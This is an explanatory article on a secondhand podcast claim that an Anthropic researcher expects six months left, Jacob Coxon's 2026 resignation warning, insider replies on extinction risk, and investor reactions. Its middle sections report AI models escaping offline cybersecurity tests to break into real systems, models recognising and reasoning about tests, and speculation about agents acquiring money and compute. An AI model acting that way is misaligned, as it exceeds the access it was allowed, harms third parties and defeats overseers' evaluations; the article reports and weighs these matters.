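# Michael Arrington's Delphi Podcast interview and the claim that an Anthropic researcher expects the world to end in six months

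## The remark and who made it

On 9 October 2026 the Delphi Podcast, an interview show about cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI), released a conversation between its host, Tommy Shaughnessy, and Michael Arrington, the founder of the technology news site TechCrunch. Shaughnessy said that a researcher from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had come to his home for dinner and talked about "enjoying my last six months". Arrington asked whether the researcher was joking.

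Shaughnessy did not name the researcher and gave only a secondhand account, with no recording or document of the original words. The account of the exchange between the two men relies on one report by RuntimeWire, a news site for technology founders and investors. A month earlier, another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

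### The two men and the show

Arrington started TechCrunch with Keith Teare in June 2005, and the internet company AOL bought it in 2010 for about $25 million. He is now an investor, and his firm, Arrington Capital, focuses on cryptocurrency. It also produces a podcast about Web3, enthusiasts' name for online services that run on blockchains. Shaughnessy, like Arrington, made his career outside AI research. *Tommy Shaughnessy*, a profile page on the crypto news site Blockworks, lists him as founding partner of Delphi Ventures, which invests in crypto companies, and co-founder of Delphi Digital, which researches them.

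The Delphi Podcast's tagline is "Conversations with Crypto Gigabrains", and most of the guests have founded or funded something in crypto. Several hosts take turns, and one listing shows 479 episodes. AI also comes up often. On 9 October 2025, exactly a year before the Arrington episode, Shaughnessy released an interview of an hour and 42 minutes with Mike McCormick, whose organisation Halcyon backs work on making advanced AI safe. The topics listed for the interview include the rivalry between the United States and China and, near the end, a segment called "20% catastrophic risk & asteroid analogy".

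So Shaughnessy already knew how people in AI safety talk about catastrophe when he told the dinner story. That makes him a better witness in one respect, because he could understand what a worried researcher meant. It may also have made him more likely to take an offhand remark as a forecast.

The Arrington episode runs for an hour and 16 minutes and is titled "It's Not AI Doom, It's a Fourth Turning". The phrase "fourth turning" comes from a theory of history that Neil Howe and William Strauss set out in the 1990s. The host of another podcast, The Realignment, summarized the theory when Howe was a guest. He said that modern life moves in generational cycles whose phases are called "turnings", and that Howe and Strauss expected the fourth turning, a period of crisis, to begin after 2008. In the theory, the crisis eventually ends, and in the subtitle of his later book Howe promises to explain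 how and when the present one will. The episode's title is therefore more hopeful than the six-month remark would suggest.

### The fear behind the remark

Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of a handful of companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. A chain of ideas that is well known in the field but strange to outsiders helps explain why someone at such a lab would talk about a last six months.

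Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People who think AI poses such a risk mostly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A superintelligence would be dangerous if its makers had failed at alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what they intend, because people might then be unable to stop or correct it. Very short timetables usually also depend on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, so that progress that used to take years might take months. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to "self-improving superintelligence", which combines two of these ideas.

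The five words quoted from the dinner mention neither AI nor a cause of death. Listeners naturally supply this background, and the researcher may well have meant it. The words also leave open what the six months are the last months of. The obvious reading is the last six months of life, which gives the anecdote its force, but they could also be the last six months of having a job that a machine cannot do.

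They also contain no probability, which is unusual, because people who worry about AI catastrophe often give one, known in the field as p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has given a range of 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just giving you their gut feeling". Even if he is right, a listener who hears 15% knows that the speaker thinks survival is much more likely than catastrophe. Someone who says "Enjoying my last six months" could be almost certain of catastrophe, if the words are meant literally, or could have a p(doom) of 5%, if they are gallows humour.

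As Shaughnessy told it, the researcher spoke in the first person, using the word "my". The paraphrase "An Anthropic researcher expects the world to end in six months" extends the remark from one person to the whole world. That is fair if the researcher had AI catastrophe in mind, since such a catastrophe would not be limited to one person. But it is still an inference, and readers who see only the paraphrase cannot tell that.

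### From the dinner table to the headline

The researcher made the remark at dinner, Shaughnessy retold it on air, and RuntimeWire wrote up the episode, so its readers get the remark third-hand.

Dinner guests exaggerate and joke, and they leave off qualifications they would add in print. The account doesn't include what the researcher said just before and after the remark, including any "if" or "probably", the question, if any, that prompted it, or the tone of voice. Arrington asked about this missing context, and only someone who was at the table could answer him with any authority.

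Shaughnessy was also retelling the remark from memory. Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, acknowledges the limits of memory in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), a memoir of events in 2022 and 2023 that is unrelated to the dinner. Vendrov had written very little down at the time, and warns readers that he is "rendering the gist of the dialogue rather than the exact words used". He adds that his selection leans towards emotionally intense moments, partly because those are easier to remember clearly. Both warnings apply to Shaughnessy's account. A host would be likely to remember a guest's remark about having six months left, and to forget duller sentences that might have softened it. The quotation "enjoying my last six months" records Shaughnessy's words on the podcast, and the researcher's may have been the same or only similar.

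RuntimeWire is an unusual source because software does most of its writing. According to Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, the Austin entrepreneur and investor Ryan Merket launched the site in May 2026, and most of its stories carry his name. Roush (2026), in *When an AI news site breaks a story*, quotes Kate Knibbs of Wired, who found that the site "didn't have any writers at all". In August, RuntimeWire published a story about a conference session where OpenAI staff discussed a hacking incident. It had no reporter in the room but published more than three hours before Wired. Merket had captured a transcript of the session's live captions and given it to his AI agents, and the story was out about six minutes later. He told Gizmodo that the system had "researched, drafted, edited, and fact-checked the story". On its ethics page, the company puts more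 emphasis on its staff, writing that "the pipeline starts and ends with people".

The journalist Mathew Ingram wrote in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* that he would not have known AI agents had done almost all the work on the conference story. But Gizmodo compared the story to a play-by-play account, without the insight a good reporter adds.

If the article on the Arrington interview was produced the same way, it probably gets striking phrases right, because the software can copy them from the transcript. It is more likely to misidentify a speaker, since automatic transcripts of a conversation can run two voices together, or to misplace the emphasis, since a person or program has to choose which of the 76 minutes to lead with. The transcript also can't supply details that were never in the audio, such as who else was at the dinner or whether the researcher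 was smiling.

RuntimeWire's headline is about the researcher, and the summary beneath it is about Arrington. Each choice is reasonable by itself, since the remark was the most startling thing in the episode and Arrington was its guest and the better-known man. Together they mislead, because someone who reads only those two lines will connect the claim with Arrington. The error is small, but it implies that Arrington has a source inside Anthropic, which he never claimed, and that he vouched for the remark, when he had asked whether it was a joke. It also obscures Shaughnessy, whom a reporter would need to call.

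Of the three accounts, RuntimeWire's is the easiest to check, because a listener can compare the article with the recorded episode. Shaughnessy's is much harder to check, because the researcher, or someone else who heard the remark, would have to come forward.

### One researcher, or most of Anthropic

The anecdote contains two claims that are easy to accept as one. The first is that a particular researcher expects to have six months left, and the second is that "most people in Anthropic" agree.

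The researcher is the best authority on their own expectations, even though people can misstate what they expect or dramatise it over dinner. If the researcher repeated the remark in earnest and on the record, that would more or less settle what this one person believes, but not whether the belief is correct. Shaughnessy's story is weaker evidence of that belief, but it is still evidence, because he was reporting a conversation he had taken part in, with a guest in his own home, and he told the story on a show that carries his name.

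The claim about "most people" needs different evidence, such as a survey of staff or at least testimony from many employees who had not all been talking to each other. One employee's impression of what colleagues think is not enough. People talk most to those who sit near them and share their worries, so a researcher with anxious colleagues can honestly report that everyone is anxious, even if most of the company is not. Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic, tells readers not to take his memoir as a description of what the company is like. He calls it "a massive organization with many silos and secrets" and says he has very little idea how it works now.

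Shaughnessy could not correct for this. He said on the podcast that the dinner guest was the only person from a leading lab he had ever spoken with in person, so he had no one else at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind whose mood he could compare. That admission is to his credit, and it belongs with the quotation whenever anyone repeats it, because it shows how little evidence supports the word "most".

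It is also unclear what the colleagues are supposed to agree with. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had gone public in September with warnings that AI could destroy humanity this decade. Somebody who shares that fear agrees with the dinner guest about the danger but may think the date absurd. Believing that AI could destroy humanity this decade is very different from believing that it will do so within six months, but over dinner a person might well describe people who hold either belief as agreeing.

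### Six months from when?

Six months from the episode's release ends on about 9 April 2027. But the researcher made the remark at a dinner before the release, and RuntimeWire's report gives no date for the dinner. If it took place in early July 2026, the six months would end in early January 2027. If it took place before early April 2026, the six months had already passed when the episode appeared, which is presumably not what Shaughnessy meant. April 2027 is therefore the latest date the words allow, and the intended date is probably earlier. How much earlier depends on when the dinner took place, which only Shaughnessy and his guests could say, and on whether the researcher meant six months literally or as a round figure for "soon".

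## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings around it, July to September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. Within a day, several people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him under their own names. Shaughnessy never identified his dinner guest, so these public statements are a much better guide to what people at the company were saying in the weeks before the podcast. Over the summer, AI models had broken out of tests at both of Coxon's employers.

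### The July break-ins and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had reached the open internet and entered another company's computer systems. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Within about a week, Anthropic announced three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

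On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement and feared that capabilities would quickly advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

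The signatories wanted a way to slow AI down in case the world needed one later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That modest request helps explain who signed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. By 9 September it had more than 1,300 signatories, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

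The signatures show that the desire for a way to slow AI development was common inside the labs, including among their leaders. They don't show how many signers feared extinction, because a person could sign this letter without thinking that AI is likely to kill everyone.

The economist Christian Catalini criticized the letter, asking why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The signatories had partly answered Sinofsky in the letter, where they accepted that no company or country would slow down alone. Coxon soon argued that this reasoning kept the race going.

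### What Coxon wrote

The thread came at the end of an eventful few days. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed "for much longer". On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the industry that week as facing a dilemma between falling behind and losing control.

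Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Engineers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and it learns by repeatedly predicting what comes next while the training software corrects its errors. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* describes the purpose as raising raw capability. Later stages shape how the model behaves and include much of the alignment work. A pretraining researcher is therefore better placed to see how quickly models are improving than to judge whether the safety methods work.

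Coxon wrote in the first post that he had resigned that day after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

In his second post, Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", and claimed that everyone had seen progress on all three. The July break-ins and that day's mathematical proof could serve as examples of the first two. The claim about power and resources was more speculative. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had just described in a personal essay how AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, but only as a possibility.

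In his third post, which made the headlines, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. This is a claim about what other people believe, and part of it rests on private conversations, as Shaughnessy's story does. But the colleagues Coxon described were on the same website and could contradict him.

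In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, an essay on how to report such claims, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that Coxon's wording is conditional and worries about what happens when people repeat it as a date. Coxon said the danger "could" arrive by around 2030, but he did not predict that everyone would be dead by then.

In the fourth post, Coxon addressed why people who believe this keep building AI. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

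The fifth and sixth posts are about who should decide and what they should do. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the affair, quotes Coxon's view that a private company should not start the final stretch from its own Slack, the office messaging service. Coxon thought a solution might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese report on the resignation, summarises the proposal as an agreement among the leading American labs on the pace of development, with a temporary halt if necessary.

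Coxon also appealed to his former colleagues, urging lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like and asking whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan read this as a call to follow Coxon's lead. That reading goes further than what Coxon said, since a researcher can call for different conditions without resigning.

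In interviews Coxon was more careful about Anthropic than the thread might suggest. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". He also described models that recognise when they are being tested and reason about it. This is a serious problem for developers because a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently elsewhere. So when Coxon called Anthropic irresponsible, he was objecting to its part in the race rather than accusing it of breaking a particular safety rule.

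Coxon published his resignation thread in September. People sometimes call it a letter, but there is no good evidence that he published a separate letter in October, when the podcast came out.

### Replies from inside the labs

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes after the thread went up. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

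Hubinger gave only a lower bound, so he might have meant 11% or 50%. His estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, from September 2026 to 2036, so someone could accept it while thinking that most of the danger comes after 2030. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero. Still, the number was not outlandish. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

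Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight than his estimate of the probability of extinction. Nobody can check that estimate, and he has no special way to measure the probability. But he runs the team that would have to carry out such a plan, so he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a post in a personal capacity that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like. They have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior", but none that reliably align them. Insofar as a plan exists, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Each generation would have to be trustworthy enough to train the next, but by his account developers do not yet know how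 to make the current one trustworthy.

Marks also wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. This is only his impression of his colleagues, but if it is right, it counts against the idea that fear of AI is mainly a habit of impressionable junior staff. He said developers carry on despite the risk because of money and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

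Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several other replies, which varied more than the headlines suggested. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he found the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

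All of these people chose to reply. Employees who thought Coxon was wrong, or who never think about extinction from one month to the next, had less reason to post. The replies show that the fear is real and that people in charge of safety teams share it, but not what proportion of Anthropic's staff feels the same way.

Anthropic said little at first. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he shared Coxon's concern about recursive self-improvement. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. But Amodei had written in the essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, while Coxon had been willing to consider a temporary ban. Paddo took this to show that the two men had never disagreed about the danger, only about who should control the technology. That seems slightly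 too neat, because people who see more danger are normally willing to give up more to avoid it. Still, the chief executive and an employee who had just resigned in protest described the risk in remarkably similar terms.

### Why this resignation spread

Several insiders had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In May 2024, during arguments about safety at OpenAI, its chief scientist and co-founder Ilya Sutskever quit. Jan Leike also left OpenAI that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

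Coxon's thread reached a far larger audience than the posts by Leike and Sharma. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, an article in Fortune, made the comparison:

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million |

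By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so this is not the number of people who read it. The rest of the thread had far fewer views. On 10 September the post about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million, while the first post had more than 150 million.

The three warnings were not quite the same, which may partly explain the difference. Leike complained about one company's priorities. Sharma's letter was vaguer and broader. Gizmodo reported that Sharma attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Coxon accused two named companies of risking everybody's life, which is much easier to understand and repeat.

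Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered most. By September 2026 many Americans were already angry with the AI industry over its data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents opposed building them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Sharma had resigned just as public opinion was turning, and Leike had resigned well before that. Resentment about electricity bills differs greatly from fear of extinction, but people who already distrust an industry may be more willing to believe an insider who calls it reckless. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, suggests that the Hugging Face break-in also helped by giving the public a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

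According to paddo, Coxon's thread overtook Sharma's by so much because of the replies. When earlier researchers resigned, their employers and colleagues mostly kept quiet. This time Hubinger, the head of alignment science, agreed within hours and gave a number, and his post alone had more than 40 million views by 10 September. This explanation is more convincing than public anger about data centres, which had been building for months without making anyone else's resignation famous. Both could be true, though, and there is no way to test how far the thread would have spread without Hubinger's reply.

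None of this makes Coxon more likely to be right. Lichtenberg cites the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Politicians still responded, and sooner than investors did. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development.

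### The case against Coxon

Coxon's short stay at Anthropic was easy to criticize. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been there four months. The headline on Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, overstated his time at the lab as three years, most of which he had spent at OpenAI. Four months is not long enough to know a large company well, so there is good reason to be cautious about his description of Anthropic's culture. His short stay matters less for his claim about what the people building AI believe, because he had spent much longer at OpenAI and Hubinger and Marks confirmed the claim from inside Anthropic.

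Other critics think talk of extinction is advertising. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls it the "human extinction humble brag". A company that says its product could wipe out humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. On this view, the labs even have to match one another's warnings, since a chief executive who sounds less alarmed than his rival seems to have the weaker model. The suspicion was reasonable in September, when both companies were preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public.

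Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months short. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to raise their price. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Hubinger's statement that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence is also hard to explain as an attempt to promote it. Axios reported that dozens of people inside the labs had sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several months, which is hard to explain as an effort to impress investors.

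Hamiel's argument is stronger against the companies than against their employees. A firm can profit from fears its staff sincerely hold. It can also profit from sounding worried in public while resisting regulation in private. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of something close to this, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Sceptics also questioned how the thread spread. They noted that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. As paddo observes, this looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) made a more serious allegation.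 Citing unnamed sources, it said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. The allegation remains unconfirmed. If it is true, Coxon misled people about the help he had, which would damage his credibility but would not change what Hubinger and Marks wrote or how dangerous AI is.

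Forlini called the thread vague, with no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and nothing that the public or regulators could act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini's criticism about remedies is unfair, since Coxon did suggest a pacing agreement and a possible temporary ban, even if he drafted no legislation. But she is right about the lack of evidence, because Coxon gave no example of misconduct. He later said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which suggests that he had no example to give, at least from Anthropic.

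Hamiel goes further and asks how AI would kill everyone. In his experience, people who predict this never describe the steps and say only that a superintelligence would "figure it out". He also objects that the prediction depends on recursive self-improvement, for which he sees no evidence, and on a superintelligence that does not exist. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) likewise described self-improving AI as hypothetical. An OpenAI announcement two days before the thread weakens Hamiel's objection about evidence. The company said it had an "automated research intern", an AI system that helps build better AI. This falls short of AI improving itself without people, but it is evidence of movement in that direction.

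His question about the steps is harder to answer. Davila Montenegro makes a similar point more patiently, arguing that someone who predicts extinction by 2030 has to show that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that the result will kill everyone. Coxon's thread is mostly about the first of these. Hamiel also cites a study by the research institute RAND, whose researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out either. He treats this as a victory for the sceptics, though it is also roughly what one would expect to find if the risk were real but small.

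Security experts drew a more practical lesson from the same July incidents. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He would not predict the future, and he conceded that alignment looks much harder than cybersecurity. But if the immediate danger is AI agents entering systems without permission, better security may be a more achievable first step. On this view, the break-ins called for tighter oversight, and panic would not help.

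Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne said even familiar defences may struggle because security teams developed them against human attackers, who have to sleep. Aggarwal said 10,000 coordinated agents that never stop trying will eventually find a way in.

Anthropic also changed its account of its incidents. In July the company attributed them mainly to operational mistakes. In September, after finding a fourth, it gave more weight to the models' own behavior, concluding that badly configured tests had made the incidents possible but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led to them. Better security can remove such opportunities, but stopping a model from trying to exploit the next one is an alignment problem, and Hubinger had just admitted that Anthropic had no plan for solving it in superintelligent systems.

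## How investors first took the warnings, August to early October 2026

### "Stop scaring everyone"

In August, a month before Coxon resigned, The Information profiled Anthropic's chief executive in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. It reported that Amodei would soon meet large fund managers ahead of the company's IPO, and that some of them wished he would "stop scaring everyone" about existential risk. The quote came from an unnamed fund manager who had met with Anthropic and may not have owned any of its shares.

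Some investors who already owned shares complained in private chats that Amodei's support for more AI regulation was hurting both Anthropic and the wider industry, and said they had little influence over him. One Silicon Valley investor had put money in despite noting an unusual risk, that Amodei didn't seem to care about making money.

Amodei had already turned down advice to sound more cheerful. Earlier in the year, at a meeting with investors and advisers, a director suggested trying to win people over by talking about benefits such as drug discovery. According to someone who was there, Amodei replied that "the stakes here are more existential". In July, during the football World Cup, Anthropic ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

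A Chinese retelling, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, was published on a financial news site on 12 August. It said investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about how it makes money, but only the first half of that is in the original report. The director at the meeting had wanted him to talk about medicine, and the investor who doubted his interest in money had written this only in his notes. The Chinese article also presented it as a current habit that Amodei writes important memos by hand to keep them from hackers. In the original, he typed them on a computer with no network connection and printed them out, and The Information confirmed in a follow-up column that this was in his early days at OpenAI.

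It did make one good point, comparing the investors to people who buy a church and then complain about the preaching. Early investors knew that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and had set the company up as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the good of society as well as profit.

On 15 August, Amodei answered some of his critics on X. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), he conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and said the best reply would be "actually curing cancer". The business website Enterprise DNA wrote that he was responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Anthropic's constant warnings were feeding the public backlash against AI. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Amodei rarely posts on X. The argument was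 mostly about lost jobs and concentrated power, so it is weak evidence of how investors regarded the risk of extinction.

Although investors grumbled, The Information's profile does not describe anyone selling a stake because of what Amodei said. Anthropic's growth gave them a strong reason to stay, with revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, thought the real test would come later, and asked, "What happens when the stock price goes down?"

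### The days after Coxon's thread

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when Coxon resigned on 8 September, so frightened investors could not sell either company's shares on an exchange. Other technology shares were the nearest substitute, and they fell slightly the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Leads a Broad Market Retreat* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.39%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which includes more technology companies, fell 0.64%.

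The site blamed interest rates. Traders thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might raise them that month, and higher rates hurt companies whose profits lie mostly in the future. Other figures from the same day support this. The Nasdaq 100, dominated by the biggest technology companies, lost only 0.24%, while the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, lost 1.35%. If fear of AI had driven the market, the biggest technology companies should have done worse than small firms with little connection to AI.

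On 10 September, Peck (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the warnings had not particularly worried many AI investors. Peck quoted four people, two of whom are analysts rather than investors. One of the analysts, Naveen Sarma of S&P, answered "No" when asked about the AI apocalypse and said that whether a company might end civilization "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings".

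The other analyst, Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on how much revenue the AI companies could earn, given how fast they had grown. He even saw a benefit in the attention, which he called "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of meetings at which a company presents itself to potential investors.

Peck also explained why talk of doom might be good for AI companies. If models are powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, so the spending will no longer be optional. This makes sense for a danger like hacking, since a bank can pay for an AI system that finds the holes in its software before an attacker does. It makes much less sense for extinction, because no customer can buy protection from a superintelligence that its own makers cannot control.

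The two investors Peck quoted were less relaxed than the headline suggested. Paul Kedrosky said investors were "all over the map". Some feared that the doom talk would prompt the White House to take a share of the company, shrinking other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger. But he worried far more about operational and security failures, and gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

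Four people are too few to represent investors in general, and their answers reflect what investors can act on more than what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction gains nothing by selling AI shares, because the money would be worthless in that event too. Malek can plan for a bad software update, but existential risk is, as Peck wrote, "hard to hedge". An investor could therefore agree with all of Coxon's thread and still buy AI shares.

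Commentators expected more trouble than the investors did. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said that a warning had reverberated through Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, "potentially complicating" the IPO. As the word "potentially" indicates, this was a guess about what investors might do. The warning was Hubinger's reply, though people sometimes connect the article's judgment with Coxon's thread. The difference matters to a possible buyer of the shares because Hubinger still worked at the company, while Coxon had left.

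Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) noted that the companies issuing these warnings could sound hypocritical because they were also spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. In the labs' defence, the article added that they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress outsiders cannot yet see.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked about how Wilson Sonsini, the law firm working on Anthropic's listing, would warn potential shareholders. In its mock draft, the company gives "no guarantee" that its products will not bring about the collapse of civilization.

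### Altman waits, Anthropic goes ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun preparing to sell shares. On 12 September, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Fortune that an IPO now would be "ill-advised", which pushed the company's listing back to 2027 at the earliest. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same day, but Anthropic continued preparing to list. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Anthropic was considering raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Investors had valued it at $965 billion earlier in the year.

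Altman and Amodei had both just said that AI development should slow down, so a difference in their public alarm cannot explain why only Altman postponed.

Money is a better explanation. Anthropic had exceptional growth to show buyers. Its annualized revenue, a recent rate of sales extended over a full year, was above $65 billion at the end of July, compared with about $9 billion at the end of 2025. But in the 11 months to August it had also agreed to spend $517 billion on computing power, and even a $100 billion share sale would cover less than a fifth of that. Ries had made the same point in August, when he said that Anthropic's need for chips and data centres gives investors "tremendous power".

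OpenAI was in a weaker position to sell. In August, SiliconANGLE had reported that the company was falling further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses. Altman may well have meant what he said about giving society time to adapt, but delay also suited OpenAI while its results trailed Anthropic's. His public remarks don't show which reason mattered more.

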